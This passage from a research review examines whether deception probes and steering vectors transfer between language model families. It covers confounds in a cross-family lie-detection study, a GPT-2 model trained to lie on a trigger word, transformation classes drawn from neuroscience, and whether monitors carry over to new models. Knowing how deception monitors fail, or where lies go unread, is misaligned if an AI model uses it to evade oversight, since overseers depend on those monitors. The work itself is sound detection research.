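so in each model the probe is a weighted sum of that model's anchor vectors. With 48 anchors and a width of 1,536, at least 1,488 dimensions can affect the score only by changing the activation's length. Successful transfer shows that the models agree about certain angles to the anchors, not that a rotation matches their whole activation spaces.

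### Rift: a lie detector carried across three families

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, using 48 neutral prompts as anchors. For each of 24 facts from geography, science and history, Nyoma recorded activations for an honest answer and for a lie told in a role-play, about two-thirds of the way through each model. Nyoma converted the activations to cosines with the anchors, then standardised each entry within each model by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardising removes further differences between the models, so the comparison allows for more than rotations and scaling.

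A probe trained on one model's lies classified another model's lies with a mean AUROC of 0.933 across the six ordered pairs of models (range 0.87 to 0.98). Nyoma added a bluffing game, in which the model had to make the user believe something false, and trained on one format and tested on the other.

| What changes between training and test | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model family | 0.933 |
| Lie format | 0.873 |
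| Both | 0.821 |

Changing the format hurt performance more than changing the model family did. At least in this small experiment, variation within each model was a bigger obstacle to a general lie detector than differences between models.

With 24 lies and 24 honest answers, the standard error is about 0.04 for a single AUROC of 0.93 and 0.06 for one of 0.82. Nyoma shuffled the labels to test whether the results could be due to chance, and all six transfers in the original format passed. But this test cannot show whether the transfers detect lying or the prompts that produced it, because shuffling breaks the labels' link with both.

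### Lies or prompts about lying

Nyoma's honest prompts were short, direct questions, while the role-play prompts set up a fiction game. The bluffing prompts also involved a game and a false answer. A probe could transfer between the role-play and bluffing prompts by detecting that the prompt describes a game, without detecting an intention to deceive.

Prompt length is another possible cue. In Nyoma's multilingual experiment, honest prompts averaged 42.8 tokens and lie prompts 72.9. Nyoma then padded the honest prompts with filler to the same length and repeated the cross-family test. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained at 0.87–0.90, but transfer in the pairs involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. The AUROC for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 dropped from 0.96 to nearly 0.

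In Phi-3, adding meaningless text to the honest questions made almost all of them look more deceptive than the lies. Nyoma notes that Phi-3 was unusually sensitive to the filler but does not resolve the problem. The result for the other two models, which passed the length control, is better evidence, but it covers only one pair of model families.

*Rift* also reports perfect transfer from English to four other languages, even with equal prompt lengths. That experiment used only Qwen2.5-1.5B, so it does not test whether different models share the feature.

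The paper's other main result, a "conflict signature", may have a similar problem. Nyoma stacks the activations for all tokens in a prompt into a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … and computes

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

A higher value means that eight directions capture less of the variation among tokens. Rotation leaves the singular values unchanged and uniform scaling cancels out, so this value can be compared across models without a map between them.

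Nyoma trained one GPT-2 model to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared, and another to give only wrong answers. The triggered lies had 2.1–2.3 times the residual rank of the second model's wrong answers, which Nyoma attributes to a conflict with the first model's knowledge. But only the lying prompts contained the trigger, and a few extra tokens can raise residual rank considerably in a short prompt. In the small GPT-2 model, residual rank was 0.165 with the trigger and nearly the same in the two conditions without it (0.076 and 0.077).

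In three chat models, role-played lies had a higher residual rank than honest answers for every fact tested. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gap remained after the honest prompts were padded to match the lies in length, with averages of 0.238 for lies and 0.179 for padded honest prompts. However, residual rank measures variety, and the padding repeated the word "Note:", which adds length but little variety.

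*Rift* has a single author, and its transfer tests use models with at most 3.8 billion parameters. Its results justify a larger experiment but do not yet establish that different model families share a deception feature.

### Reading a lie without being able to cause one

Nyoma also tried to steer Qwen2.5-1.5B with the average difference between its own activations on lies and on honest answers. Adding this vector did not produce a plausible false answer for any of eight facts, and subtracting it when the model was lying did not restore the truth in any of eight cases. An earlier, looser test had counted all eight additions as successes because the correct word disappeared, but the answers were incoherent, such as "Snowfall" in response to a question about Everest.

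Nyoma's evidence is too weak to support the conclusion that deception is readable but not writable. Steering failed in all eight attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%, at 95% confidence. The steering vector was also different from the transferred probe, which Nyoma had fitted to cosines. In GPT-2, moving activations in the honest direction raised the number of correct answers from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20, averaged over three runs. Nyoma never transferred a steering vector from one model to another, so the claim about intervention across models remains untested.

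The incoherent answers may indicate what the vector represents. Nyoma describes them as "fiction-mode text", which we would expect if the vector mostly encoded role-play. A probe for role-play would detect every lie in a dataset where all the lies are role-played, and steering with it would make the model tell stories.

A probe that detects the right concept can be a poor steering vector. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker's best probes changed the models' answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did when both disrupted neutral text equally. In their tests of another feature, whether a model can answer a question, transferred probes kept 89–96% of their above-chance performance, while transferred steering vectors had 30–79% of the native vectors' effect on abstaining from uncertain answers.

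Merrill and Srivastava show that some interventions on deception generalise between situations. They used the card game to select fewer than 10% of each model's attention heads, then replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from honest continuations. In other situations, this reduced the per-token probability of the deceptive sentence by 31–77%. Replacements taken from unrelated lies also reduced it, by 19–69%, so part of the effect was general disruption. In one model, a steering vector built from the selected heads lowered the rate of deception from 63.0% to 51.9%. They again applied each intervention only to the model it came from.

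### A test that separates deception from surface cues

A better cross-model test would compare lies and honest answers that follow exactly the same prompt. Merrill and Srivastava's method makes this possible, because a model sampled repeatedly in the same situation sometimes lies and sometimes doesn't. Prompt length, role-play and instructions then cannot distinguish the two groups. The researcher should keep only facts that the model states correctly when asked plainly, and should use three comparisons:

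| Comparison | What it holds constant | Result expected from a deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lies and honest answers to the same prompt | The prompt | High AUROC |
| Lies and confident honest mistakes | The falsehood of the answer | High AUROC |
| Honest answers with and without role-play | Honesty | About 0.5 |

The mistakes need to be confident ones because a probe could otherwise succeed by detecting uncertainty.

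The researcher would train the probe on model A's lies in one situation, such as the card game, and test it on model B's lies in another, such as the car sale. The map between the models should be fitted on neutral text. The researcher should also run the same tests on a probe trained only to detect role-play and on a classifier that uses only the words. If either performs as well as the deception probe, a surface cue is enough to explain the transfer. With about 200 lies and 200 honest answers, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.8 would be about 0.02.

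To test the intervention claim, the researcher would map A's steering vector into B and compare its effect with that of random vectors sent through the same map, all adjusted to disrupt neutral text equally. The researcher would use the rules of the situation to judge whether B lied. They should also check that B can still answer the underlying questions plainly while steered, since a vector that impairs B's recall of the facts would change its answers without changing its honesty.

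If the probe passes but the mapped vector steers B no better than the random vectors do, testing B's own vector can help explain why. If B's own vector works, the map has lost something needed for steering. If it also fails, the models may share a sign of deception that can be read but not controlled with either vector.

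## How to justify a choice of transformation class

Two models can share a deception feature under affine maps but not under rotations. A researcher who reports only the affine result needs a reason for allowing affine maps. It isn't enough that they worked, because a sufficiently flexible map will always work. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) observes that the debate over similarity measures has been about which transformations a measure should ignore. Nobody has an outside standard for a good similarity score, so researchers can check a measure only against controls within the comparison.

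A researcher can justify a transformation class in three main ways. They can allow the maps that leave a model's outputs unchanged, the strictest class of maps that relates the members of a reference population, or the maps that the intended use needs.

### Maps that leave the outputs unchanged

If a change to a model's internals never affects its output, it arguably changes only our description of the model. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, therefore requires any measurement meant to describe the function a model computes to give the same value before and after such a change. In models with RMSNorm, these changes include every rotation of the residual stream. In models with LayerNorm, they include only rotations that keep the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed, unless the weights first absorb the mean subtraction.

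Parallel analysis, a common method, fails this requirement because rotating the activations can change its result. It shuffles each coordinate separately, then estimates the number of meaningful directions by counting those that vary more in the real data than in the shuffled data. Suppose the activations vary only along (1, 0), with a variance of 1. Shuffling leaves that variance at 1, so the count is zero. After a 45-degree rotation, the two coordinates vary together, each with a variance of 0.5. Shuffling now breaks the link between them, so the largest variance in any direction falls from 1 to about 0.5, and the count is one. In one of Karasan's experiments, rotations that preserved the model's output changed the count for 1,141 of 1,200 texts.

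One objection is that this standard allows different maps in different parts of a model. At the final layer it allows every invertible linear map, even though *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) shows that such a map can change cosine similarities substantially. In the middle of the residual stream it allows only rotations, and for ReLU neurons only permutations and positive rescaling. A defender of the standard can accept this, because the architecture does differ between those places.

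A more serious problem is that output-preserving maps relate a model to a rewritten copy of itself. Separately trained models compute different functions, so no output-preserving map turns one into the other, and the identifiability theorems help only when the outputs match exactly. The standard therefore sets only a minimum: the class should include the output-preserving maps, because otherwise it could fail to match a model with its own copy. It doesn't settle how much more flexible the class should be.

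For two models to give equal outputs, their output vectors must correspond as well as their activations. Nielsen and colleagues point out that two models' final activations can be linearly related while their output vectors are not related by the inverse transpose of the same map. In an extreme case, model B has the same final activations as model A, but every difference between its output vectors has the opposite sign. B then ranks all the tokens in reverse order, yet CCA on the activations gives a perfect score.

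Researchers may also care about how a model responds to further training, not just its current outputs. Nielsen and colleagues note that the inventors of CKA chose rotations partly because rotating the coordinates does not change how gradient descent behaves. A general linear map does change it, so two models with identical outputs could respond differently to the same fine-tuning. But rotations may be too strict for some data. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) warns that when the inputs have symmetries, the changes that preserve a network's function may not be rotations.

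### The Inter-Animal Transform Class

Neuroscientists face the same choice when they compare artificial networks with brains, and it is harder because no two brains are alike. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, propose using the resemblance between typical animals of the same species as the baseline. If predicting one monkey's visual cortex from another's requires a linear map, a researcher may also use a linear map to compare a network with a monkey.

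Thobani and colleagues develop this into the Inter-Animal Transform Class (IATC), which they define as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between members of a population as accurately as possible. Even the best mapping may be imperfect, because two animals can differ in which stimuli they fail to tell apart.

Taken literally, the definition makes the strictest set for ten recorded animals a list of 90 maps, one for each ordered pair. An eleventh animal would probably not fit any of them. The population therefore has to include unrecorded animals, and the class has to work for them too. In practice, Thobani and colleagues use two tests to compare a few familiar classes.

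The first is accuracy within an area: a map should predict one subject's responses from the same brain area, or the same network layer, in another subject. The second is separation between areas: the same class should do much worse when the areas differ. A silhouette score combines the two:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average dissimilarity between responses from the same area in different subjects, and b is the average between responses from different areas. The numbers are invented to illustrate how a transformation class can score badly by being too strict or too flexible.

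| Class | Same area (a) | Different areas (b) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Suitable | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Too flexible | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

A very strict class makes everything look different, including things that should match. A very flexible class makes everything look alike.

### Zippering

Thobani and colleagues began with a simulated population of image networks that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Linear maps between the same layers of two networks were only moderately accurate in the middle layers. This was because of the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its summed input, and not because the networks had learned quite different representations.

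These networks use the softplus activation function, ln(1 + eˣ). Suppose a unit in network A receives x and its counterpart in network B receives −x.

| x | A before | B before | A after softplus | B after softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 2.13 | 0.13 |

Before softplus, B's values are A's multiplied by −1. After softplus, the three pairs of values no longer lie on a straight line, so no affine map from A's unit to B's fits all three.

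In the simulated networks, inputs to the activation function were close to linearly related between networks at every layer. The activation function disrupted that relation, and the next layer's weighted sums restored it. Thobani and colleagues call this "zippering". Their Zippering Transform inverts softplus on the first network's responses, applies a fitted linear map, and then applies softplus again to predict the second network's responses. In the example, it recovers B's values exactly.

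The Zippering Transform predicted responses much better than linear regression did. A seven-layer MLP trained on a million response patterns was not substantially more accurate, which suggests that the transform was near the maximum possible accuracy. The transform also separated the layers better than the MLP did, probably because a deep network can do some of the computation that turns one layer's responses into another's. Soft matching was too restrictive. It matched individual units so poorly that the same layer looked different in two networks, and it rated layers 2 and 3 as less alike than layers 2 and 4.

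The results for real brains were similar, although the best class differed.

| Population | Data | Most accurate class tested |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated networks | Responses to 10,000 images | Zippering Transform and MLP, about equal |
| Mice | Electrode recordings from 31 animals and 6 brain areas, 118 stimuli | Approximate Zippering Transform |
| Humans | Brain scans of 7 visual areas, 1,000 images | Ridge regression |

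The mouse version of the Zippering Transform has to approximate the activation function because nobody knows its exact form in real neurons. In humans, the transform came close to ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) but did not beat it, perhaps because brain scans are too coarse to show the effect of the nonlinearity. Soft matching was the least accurate method in mice and also did poorly in humans. In both species, it separated brain areas less well than ridge regression. There was too little human data to train an MLP, so a more flexible class might have predicted the human responses better.

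### Mapping in both directions

Any two members of a population should predict each other, so prediction between a candidate model and the brain has to work in both directions. Testing only whether the model predicts the brain can show that the model contains what the brain area represents, but it can miss extra features that the brain area lacks.

Thobani and colleagues found that the direction of a linear map can change the result of a comparison. They compared ordinary image networks with networks trained under a spatial constraint that imitates the layout of the visual cortex. Maps from network to brain barely distinguished the two kinds, but maps from brain to network separated them strongly, and networks with a moderate constraint scored best. Mapping from brain to network has its own weakness in animal studies, because researchers record only a sample of neurons and the missing ones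 might have predicted the network's features. Language models do not have this problem, since every activation is available.

Even with a good transformation class, high prediction accuracy is not enough to show that two systems are similar. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes judging a model's similarity to a brain against the similarity between brains. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, applied this standard to 47 vision models and scans of ten people watching short videos. With linear maps, the best models predicted people's responses at least as well as another person's brain did in almost all regions. But a model of an early visual area should match later areas less well, as one person's early area does when compared with another person's later areas. When they compared these patterns across regions using RSA,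 every model matched the brains less well than another person's brain did.

### A proposal for language models

The same procedure could be used to choose a class for language models, with separate training runs of one recipe in place of animals. No published study appears to have done this for refusal, deception or honesty. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Train perhaps ten models that differ only in their random seeds and data order, including the safety training.
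2. Fit permutations, rotations, affine maps and small neural networks between some of the models, and score them on new texts and on the remaining models.
3. Keep the strictest class that is about as accurate as the most flexible one and still separates different layers and concepts.
4. Use that class to compare a model from another family with members of the population, in both directions.

If the new model fits about as well as another training run would, the researcher can say that it shares the representation as closely as runs of the same recipe do. If it fits only under a more flexible class, the two families are related more loosely than two such runs.

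For the separation test, the wrong layer should be far from the right one, as layer 24 is from layer 8. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream hold mostly the same running sum, so a good map could match layer 12 with layer 13 without being too flexible. The researcher could also compare only what each layer adds to the stream.

The wrong concept should be one that people could confuse with the right one. For refusal it could be harmfulness, tested on harmless requests the model refuses and harmful ones it answers. For deception it could be role-play or an honest mistake. A single map should carry all these concepts at once, because a rotation can send any one direction to any other. If a class can match A's harmfulness direction to B's refusal direction on new prompts as easily as it matches refusal to refusal, while carrying the other concepts correctly, it is too flexible to support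 a claim about refusal.

Zippering also suggests that linear maps may work well for the residual stream, which has no activation function applied to it unit by unit, but less well for MLP neurons after their activation function. With a language model, the researcher can record the neurons' inputs directly instead of undoing the function. GELU, a common activation function, can't be undone anyway, because different inputs can give the same output.

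The main objection is that researchers have to choose the population. Biological species provide a ready-made population of brains, but models have no comparable boundary. If the population includes models with different sizes, training data and safety methods, relating them will probably require a more flexible class, and more models outside the population will then appear to match. Thobani and colleagues raise a related concern that the different random seeds in their simulation may not produce the kind of variation found between real brains. Researchers can at least name the population when they report a match, so that readers know what counts as "the same".

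The estimated class could also be wrong for the concept of interest. Ten training runs might produce models that represent grammar and topic similarly but refusal differently. Evidence from ordinary text would then support the class in general but give little support for using it on refusal.

### Whatever the intended use needs

The most practical way to choose a transformation class is to start with the purpose of the comparison. An operator who wants to reuse a monitor needs a map that preserves the probe's scores and threshold, even if it changes angles. A researcher who wants to compare the angle between the deception and refusal directions in two models needs a rotation. Someone who wants to reuse SAE labels needs the entries to correspond one to one. This fits Geiger, Harding and Icard's view that the right restriction depends on the system and the task.

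The intended use determines which question to ask about whether two models share a feature, but the answer depends on evidence rather than on what is useful to claim. Once the operator specifies the monitor's acceptable error rates, an experiment can show whether the transferred probe meets them. Höfling and colleagues similarly distinguish tools that predict brain responses from models of how the brain computes. An affine map might produce an excellent monitor without supporting the claim that both models detect lies in the same way.

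A harder objection is that the map may be used in situations nobody can test in advance, such as future lies. Given the triviality theorem, passing causal tests on known inputs is not enough, so the researcher needs a reason to expect the map to generalise. The population approach can provide some evidence, because it tests whether maps of a given class transfer concepts to models and texts that weren't used to fit them. The researcher should also choose the class before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever class made the transfer succeed and then claim that the use required it.

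### Can networks of different sizes share content?

Philosophers had a version of this debate in the 1990s. Paul Churchland had proposed that a network's concepts are positions in its activation space, and that nearby positions have similar meanings. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied in 1992 that this works only within one space. If two networks have different numbers of units, their spaces have different numbers of dimensions, and Churchland had not explained how to tell whether a position in one space meant the same as a position in the other.

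Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, argued that two networks can be compared even if their dimensions do not match. They correlated the distances between activations in the two networks, a form of representational similarity analysis (RSA) that they defended again in a 2000 article. Rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling either network's activations does not change the result, so their method amounts to a choice of transformation class.

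Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on small networks that sorted colour samples into five categories. Networks with 3 to 10 hidden units had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another, compared with 0.23 to 0.33 between the hidden activations and the inputs, so differences in size were no obstacle in this task. Differences in input encoding mattered more. Three ways of encoding the colours gave correlations above 0.8, but these encodings were already similar. In the second experiment, networks trained on a fourth, very different encoding correlated with the others at only about 0.3, which they attributed mainly to shorter training.

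Fodor and Lepore (1999) objected in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that the method compares states of networks, while the dispute was about what those states mean. Even if a small space fits perfectly inside a larger one, the extra dimensions can change a concept. Suppose two people agree about how hard, heavy and dark rocks are, but one of them also believes that rocks are alive. Their concepts of a rock match on every dimension they share, yet it is doubtful that the concepts are the same. Function can change too. A pattern of activity that makes an animal with a small brain flee may not have that effect in a larger brain, where the active neurons connect to additional ones.

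Matching distances can also mislead when a test set contains a shortcut. If the word "bomb" appears in every harmful prompt and no harmless one, a model that detects the word and a model that detects the harm could place the prompts at the same distances from each other. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that RSA has led researchers to incorrect conclusions about mechanisms when comparing brains with deep networks.

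Churchland's supporters could reply that content depends on how a network's internal relations correspond to relations in the world. Townsend (2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to test several accounts of this kind. But requiring distances to match is probably too strict for the final layer of a language model, since two models with identical outputs could then count as having different concepts.

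### Four hard cases

A reseeded twin is a model trained with the same recipe but a different random seed. The outputs standard doesn't settle even this case, which seems the easiest, because the two models' outputs are only nearly equal. The population standard counts the twin as a match almost by definition, since runs like it set the baseline. That is reasonable for word meanings but risky for safety features. If one run in ten learned to deceive, its deception would count as normal variation. Testing the monitor on the twin would be more informative than applying either standard.

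If a wider model's extra dimensions don't affect its outputs, the outputs standard can treat it as equivalent to the narrower model. If they do, the models differ, and maps from the narrow model to the wide one should fail to predict some of what the wide model represents. A population can include models of somewhat different sizes, just as human neocortical neuron counts differ by up to a factor of two. For a monitor, the practical worry is the one Fodor and Lepore raise. The wide model might distinguish "harmful" from "harmful but permitted", so that the old harmfulness direction no longer has the same role in deciding whether to refuse.

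An untrained network has the same output-preserving symmetries as a trained one with the same architecture, so those symmetries cannot show which of the two has learned anything, although comparing their outputs would. In the population approach, the untrained network is a useful control. If a class of maps fits it as well as it fits a new trained run, either the class is too flexible or the test texts are too easy. The untrained network could still pass a test based on use. If a monitor only has to detect forbidden words, their embeddings may be enough, even though the network has no concept of harm.

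The last case is a model that represents deception but never acts on it. If no later layer reads the representation, removing it changes no output, so under the outputs standard the model is equivalent to one without it. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three criteria for whether a state represents something in a given task: it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information for the task, and the state can be wrong. An unread deception direction meets the first criterion but not the second. If the model uses the direction to recognise lies in other people's messages, the direction meets the second criterion for that task, but not for producing lies.

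Population maps fitted to ordinary text might miss this direction. A safety researcher would still want to find it, since fine-tuning could connect it to the model's answers. The researcher could remove the direction and check whether the outputs change, which would test whether the model uses it now. Repeating this on a copy of the model fine-tuned on a few examples of deception would test how easily the model could start using it.
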